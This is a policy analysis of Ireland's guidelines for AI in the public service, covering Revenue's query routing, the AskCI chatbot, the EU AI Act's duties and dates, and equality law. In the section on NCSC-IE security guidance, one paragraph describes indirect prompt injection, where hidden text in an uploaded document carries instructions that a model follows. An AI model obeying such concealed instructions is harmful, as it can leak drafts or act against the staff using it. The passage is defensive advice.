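The clearest result comes from Revenue, the tax authority. Taxpayers used to pick a category for their query from a drop-down menu. They now describe the problem in their own words, and a language model decides which department should answer. Ruth Kennedy, a revenue commissioner, told a conference that the share of queries reaching the right department rose from 70% to 98%, as reported in *The tAIxman* (Ross, 2025). These are Revenue's own figures, with no period or sample given, but the reported gain is large and accuracy is easy to measure on this task. Mistakes also do little harm, because a misdirected query delays the answer but doesn't lead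 to a wrong tax bill. The gain can't be attributed to the guidelines, since the system Kennedy described was already running before they existed.

Revenue also gave all 7,000 of its staff a "Revenue helper", which answers questions from the authority's own material. This reduces the risk of invented answers, but Ross overstates the benefit in writing that it avoids the risk, because a model can still misread a correct source. Kennedy noted that links to the sources let staff check the answers. She wanted AI to deal with 98% of queries eventually and expected a smaller, better-paid workforce, which is in tension with the minister's later assurance that AI is not meant to reduce staff numbers. By January 2026 she was more guarded, telling the Oireachtas AI committee that staff might move to other work but that this would take time to understand, according to the Irish Examiner's *Citizens information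 website reports 20% fall in traffic*. Revenue also told the committee that it does not use AI to make tax-related decisions.

The Citizens Information Board, which explains rights and entitlements to the public, built the AskCI chatbot partly because it was losing readers. Traffic to its website fell by 19% in 2025, with the fall beginning in March as search engines started to put AI summaries above their results. The board's chief executive, Graham Long, said that such summaries often contained outdated or inaccurate information. AskCI made a modest start, answering almost 3,000 questions in 1,300 sessions by January 2026. These figures don't show how often the answers were right, which is what matters to a person deciding whether to claim a payment. The guidelines can keep officials off free AI tools, but they can't stop citizens from using such tools to get information about public services,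 as many now do.

The Department of Foreign Affairs was then piloting Ask Finn, an internal chatbot that helps officials process passports, according to RTÉ's *Passport Service, Revenue to discuss use of AI at Oireachtas committee*. The reports of the hearing include no results for the chatbot.

At the Department of Agriculture, the system for finding errors in grant applications was still in development in May 2025. By October the department was using AI with certain grant applications, officials told the committee. The only published result is for a slightly different use, identifying possible breaches of customers' data. Catherine Dempsey, the department's head of data management, said that this once took staff weeks and that AI now does it in minutes or seconds, RTÉ reported. She gave no figures for missed breaches or false alarms.

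### Thirty to forty pilots

In October 2025, Marianne Cassidy, the Department's assistant secretary for public service transformation, told the Oireachtas AI committee that public bodies had run 30 to 40 AI pilots, with results from positive to negative, according to the Irish Examiner's *Artificial intelligence not the 'the be all and end all'*. The main lesson was that a body needs to put its data in order first, because the output was poor where the data were disorderly. Slides from November 2024 by Barry Lowry, the Government Chief Information Officer, published by the Housing Agency (2024), had already listed "Poor Information Management" among the challenges. They also listed three early pilots: a customer service bot, a policy research assistant and a knowledge database.

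Lowry told the committee about a chatbot for people starting a business, which students at Dublin City University tried out. Its developers thought they had considered everything. The students who were serious about setting up a business found it patronising and felt it went too far in trying to help. Neither a test of factual accuracy nor a planning form would have caught this.

Cassidy and Lowry's account of mixed results is believable, because they were promoting the guidelines and had little reason to exaggerate the failures. It is much less useful for judging how well AI works in the public service, because the press reports of their evidence don't list the pilots, define success or give the number that failed. "Positive to negative" could therefore describe two failures or twenty. The hearing in January 2026 is weaker evidence still, because the committee had set out to hear about successful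 programmes. William Fry's *Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence Publishes 85 Recommendations* covers the committee's first interim report, which recommended a public register of AI systems that would at least show which systems exist.

Lowry also told the committee that the guidelines offered "guardrails" and could not set out the technical detail of how a body should use AI, according to The Irish Times' *Government working on plan to use AI and apps*. His office was working on a plan to publish a set of problems that no product on the market solves and fund start-ups to solve them. It would use the EU's innovation partnership, a procedure in which a public body pays for research and then buys the resulting product. Ireland had never used the procedure.

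### Securing the systems

NCSC-IE's guidance of June 2026 supplied some of the missing technical detail, applying seven security principles across the life of an AI system. In 2023 the centre had wanted generative AI restricted by default, but it now wrote that public bodies must shift their focus from whether to adopt AI to how to do so securely. That goes further than the Department, whose Decision Framework still begins with whether AI is the right solution, although NCSC-IE tells teams to complete that framework first.

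The guidance is most useful on ordinary office chatbots. In one worked example, an imaginary department of about 500 staff introduces a browser-based assistant. Staff may submit public information, working drafts and other non-sensitive content, but not case files, personal data or classified material. They log in through the department's own system and must complete training before they get access. A small group tries the assistant for four weeks before everyone else gets it.

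The training covers the danger of hidden content in uploaded documents, which most users would not think of. The model processes everything in a document, including tracked changes and hidden text. A file from outside may therefore leak an earlier draft, or contain concealed instructions that the model follows, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. NCSC-IE wants staff to upload only documents whose full contents they have inspected. This is good advice, but people will often ignore it because they upload long documents to avoid reading them.

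NCSC-IE also sees an approved assistant as a way to reduce shadow AI, the use of unauthorised AI tools by staff. The department scans its network every month for these tools to see whether staff are moving to the approved one or using both. Providing an approved assistant is a sensible complement to the ban on free tools, since staff with no alternative are more likely to break the ban.

The department also logs who used the assistant, when, what they typed and how it responded, and its security team reviews the log monthly. The log provides oversight that free tools lack, but it also gives the employer a detailed record of how each person works, which is close to what Fórsa's members feared when they raised worker monitoring. Because a public body holds the log, journalists and others could request it under freedom of information law.

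## How the guidelines relate to the AI Act and to equality law

The AI Act and Irish equality law bind public bodies whether or not they follow the guidelines. The guidelines use the Act's risk categories, but they are much weaker on equality law. According to IHREC, they do not mention Irish public bodies' main equality duty.

### The four classes of risk

The Act mostly regulates uses of AI, so the same language model can fall into different classes depending on what a public body uses it for. Sheehan lists the guidelines' four classes without an example of each, so the examples here come from applying the Act to Irish public services.

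| Class in the guidelines | Effect of the AI Act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Bans the use | A school runs software that infers pupils' emotions from their faces |
| High risk | Allows the use, with safeguards | A council screens applications for a disability housing grant |
| Limited risk | Requires openness about the use of AI | The AskCI chatbot answers questions about entitlements |
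| No risk (more often called "minimal") | Adds almost no duties | A hospital forecasts how many bandages to order |

The Department of Enterprise's summary also lists social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images among the banned practices. Some of the bans are narrower than the summary suggests. For example, it lists "profiling individuals for prediction of criminal activity", but the Act bans such predictions only if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support an assessment that starts from facts about a crime.

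The AI Act lists most of the uses it treats as high-risk. The list includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits and services, so it covers the council's screening. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, and the council might argue that its software only sorts applications before an official decides. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and software that assesses applicants' income and health probably profiles them.

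The interim guidelines' test is broader than the AI Act's: it covers any possible effect on rights or well-being, so it would include a program that sets nurses' shifts. Under the Act, that program is high-risk only if it does something more specific, such as allocating work according to people's behaviour or personal traits. A program that only matches available nurses to empty shifts probably isn't high-risk.

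The Act's approach is easier to apply, but it can miss harm that legislators did not list. A chatbot that wrongly tells a widow she can't claim a pension may cost her a lot of money, yet it would normally be classed as limited-risk under the Act. The Government of Ireland also overlooked this kind of harm in 2024, when it gave chatbots as an example of low risk despite its own broad test. A team would do well to check the Act's list first and then still ask the older question about rights and well-being.

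### What the Act requires of public bodies

The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Most public bodies are deployers. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it and ensure that it is accurate and secure. The interim guidelines instead made the user responsible for a system's trustworthiness.

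A public body becomes a provider if it builds a high-risk system for its own use, or if it uses a general tool for a high-risk purpose that the supplier did not intend. A council that bought an AI assistant to draft letters and then used it to judge grant applications could take on the provider's duties without the technical knowledge to meet them. This is a good reason to include the cost of legal work when comparing building with buying.

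As the deployer of a high-risk system, the council would have these main duties:

- **Human oversight.** The council must assign trained, competent people with the authority to oversee the system. It must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.
- **Transparency.** It must tell applicants that the system makes decisions about them or helps to make them. An applicant whom a decision significantly affects can ask for an explanation of the system's role.
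- **Registration.** It must register its use of the system in an EU database, and it may not use a listed system that the provider has failed to register.
- **A fundamental rights impact assessment.** It must complete this before first using the system and send the results to the supervising authority.

The oversight duty is weaker than the interim rule on high-risk decisions, because the Act does not generally require a person to make each decision. An employer must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This duty does not include the consultation that unions asked for in May 2025.

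The rights assessment is the most demanding of these duties. The council has to describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what specific harm they could suffer and how staff will oversee the system. It also has to plan what it will do if the harm happens, including how people can complain. It can reuse parts of its data protection impact assessment, but that assessment starts with the people whose data the council processes. A wrongly refused grant also harms the rest of the household, about whom the council may hold no data.

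The AI literacy duty covers ordinary office tools as well as high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires deployers to take measures to give their staff a sufficient understanding of AI. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments and the Commission itself to encourage literacy. The proposal would not change the separate requirement to train the people who oversee high-risk systems.

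### The dates, and how far the guidelines go

The bans and the literacy duty have applied since February 2025. Most of the remaining rules, including those on high-risk uses, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules because the supporting technical standards were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that the high-risk rules would apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as public benefits, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

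| Duty | Applies from | Treatment in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Partly covered, through training and an awareness programme for generative AI |
| Openness about chatbots and some AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Covered, and more broadly than in the Act |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Covered in general terms, with an accountable person at every stage |
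| Registration of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Absent from press accounts |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | 2 December 2027 | Absent from press accounts, which mention only the data protection assessment |

The guidelines are stricter than the Act on AI-written text because they call for notice whenever AI has generated an output. Under the Act, a public body must disclose that AI generated a text only if it publishes the text to inform people about matters of public interest. Even then, the Act exempts text, such as a press release, that a person has reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility.

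The two apparent omissions were understandable in May 2025, when the duties were over a year away, but a body buying a system now may still be using it when the duties take effect. The body will need information from the supplier to complete the assessment, which is easier to get before signing the contract.

The Act gives a public body until 2 August 2030 to make a high-risk system comply if the body started using it before the new rules apply and nobody significantly changes its design. This gives public bodies an incentive to install a system in November 2027 instead of January 2028. In the meantime, people affected by the system have to rely mainly on data protection law, equality law and any voluntary steps the body takes under the guidelines.

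### The Irish law and the supervisors

The AI Act applies directly in Ireland, but the state needed its own law to set up supervision and penalties. The government introduced the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill in early July 2026. The Anglo Celt's *Government introduces AI Bill* (2026) reports that Niamh Smyth, the minister for digital transformation, presented it as essential to protecting citizens while supporting innovation. Catherine Connolly has since signed it, according to the President of Ireland's *President Connolly signs the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*. Her signature makes the Bill law, but some parts may not be in force yet, because ministers often bring Irish Acts into effect in stages.

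The new AI Office is responsible for coordinating how Ireland implements the EU rules. The government had appointed its chairwoman and board by 5 August, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026). The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) had called for an independent office with a dedicated budget, a commissioner and technical experts, as reported in The Irish Times' *AI use in public services carries ‘high risks’, committee hears* (2025). A board may put some distance between the office and ministers, but ministers will still need to avoid interfering when the office deals with a government department.

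Ireland has spread supervision across 15 national authorities, as The Irish Times (2026) noted in an editorial, so the office will not supervise everything itself. The authority responsible for a public service AI system depends on what the system does. For police, migration and court systems, the Act requires a data protection regulator or a similarly independent authority. It is much less clear whom a person should approach about a council's grant system, which involves housing, disability and personal data at once. The Act also leaves each country to decide how far its authorities may fine public bodies.

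IHREC has a different role, as one of nine Irish bodies that protect fundamental rights under Article 77 of the Act. It can demand the documents that the Act requires for a high-risk system, and if they are not enough to show whether somebody breached people's rights, it can ask the supervising authority to organise a test of the system. It can't impose a fine under this article. IHREC asked for ring-fenced funding over several years and more clarity about the supervisory model in *AI poses threats to privacy, dignity, and equality if not properly regulated*, a press release on its appearance before the Oireachtas AI committee. The funding matters because reading a supplier's technical documents takes expertise that an equality body would not normally have.

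### The missing equality duty

Section 42 of the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission Act 2014 created the Public Sector Duty. In all its work, a public body must have regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, promote equality of opportunity and protect the human rights of its staff and the people it serves. In its strategic plan, it must assess the equality and human rights issues relevant to its work, and it must report on progress each year. If a body appears to be failing in this duty, IHREC can invite it to carry out a review, but the section does not by itself give anyone a right to sue.

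IHREC (2025) wrote to the Department about the guidelines and this duty on 13 October 2025. Its chief commissioner, Liam Herrick, raised the matter with the Oireachtas AI committee on 21 October. The Irish Examiner's *Civil liberties groups caution against public bodies using AI* previewed the hearing. IHREC called the omission of the duty "extremely concerning" because the duty covers how public bodies procure, design and use AI.

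IHREC also cited its annual poll, in which 73% of people were worried about AI's effect on society and 68% were concerned about its use by the government and public services. Only 22% thought the government was regulating technology companies effectively. The poll gives reason not to assume that the public already trusts official uses of AI, but it does not show that naming a statute in a guide for officials would change anyone's mind. IHREC's legal argument is strong enough without the poll.

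The Department has a reasonable defence. In its fairness principle, it already tells public bodies to look for unfair bias in their data and mitigate it, and the Public Sector Duty applies whether or not the guidelines repeat it. The Equal Status Acts also prohibit discrimination in services on grounds including disability and membership of the Traveller community. If the council's software turned down Travellers because of their addresses, they could bring a discrimination case without relying on the guidelines.

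But the duty covers more than data, as the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands shows. The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, and a model it used to select claims for checking treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. A test for bias could have found that. Officials also demanded large repayments over small errors, and no test of the data would have shown that this policy was unjust. A public body that took the Irish duty seriously would have to consider the policy too, and whether to automate it at all.

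The duty also covers promoting equality, while the fairness principle, as Sheehan reports it, is about limiting bias. A council could meet the principle with software that treats every application alike and still do nothing for people who struggle to complete the form. IHREC is therefore right that the principle is no substitute for the duty. The omission does not remove anyone's rights, but an official could complete the Department's tools without learning that the duty exists. The Department could fix much of this by adding a question to the Canvas.

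It does not appear to have done so or to have published a reply. The latest known version of the guidelines, the Government of Ireland file from September 2025, predates IHREC's letter.

### What the Oireachtas committee recommended

The Oireachtas AI committee took up IHREC's objection in its first interim report of December 2025, which drew on seven public meetings, according to William Fry. Five of its 85 recommendations bear directly on the guidelines:

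- Public bodies should have to carry out algorithmic impact assessments (recommendation 18).
- There should be published annual reports (48).
- The guidelines should cite the Public Sector Duty (50).
- The state should keep a public register of AI systems (53).
- Public bodies should get guidance on procuring AI (56).

Citing the duty would take the least work, since it needs only a few sentences. Impact assessments would take more, but they could introduce early much of what the AI Act will require in December 2027, and could also cover systems outside the Act's high-risk list. If the government adopts them, it should combine them with the data protection and fundamental rights assessments, because a small public body that has to fill in three overlapping forms will probably copy its answers from one to the next.

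OneCore's *New Generative AI Guidelines In Ireland*, a secondary account, suggests that the guidelines already contain two of these measures. It lists an "AI Register and Algorithmic Impact Assessments" among the Department's tools. This is probably a mistake, because neither the Government of Ireland's page for the guidelines nor Sheehan mentions either measure. It would also be odd for the committee to recommend a register seven months later if one already existed.

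The ICCL had also proposed a public register. The EU database will not replace one, because it mainly covers high-risk systems and keeps police and migration entries out of public view. It would probably leave out Revenue's query router and the AskCI chatbot. A national register could include both, so a person who received an odd decision or answer could at least find out whether AI was involved.

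Britain's experience shows how such a register can fail. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish details of their algorithmic tools. *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* (April 2026), a report by the National Economic and Social Council (NESC), which advises the Irish government on long-term policy, also mentions the standard. The British government made the standard mandatory for its departments, but a UK parliamentary committee found that there were only 33 records by January 2025. An Irish register would need somebody to chase missing entries, and probably a rule that public bodies must register a system before they start using it.

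The committee can't compel the government to act, and the government does not appear to have published a point-by-point response. Some later measures overlap with the recommendations. The National Cyber Security Centre's guidance of June 2026 lists questions for buyers to ask suppliers, mostly about security, and the AI Advisory Unit, promised in February, could help with procurement. Neither provides a register or adds the equality duty to the guidelines.

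The committee issued a second report in June 2026 and was finalising a third in October. In *Oireachtas committee members 'sought to water down report on artificial intelligence'*, Brennan (2026) reported an allegation that some members had tried to weaken the text.
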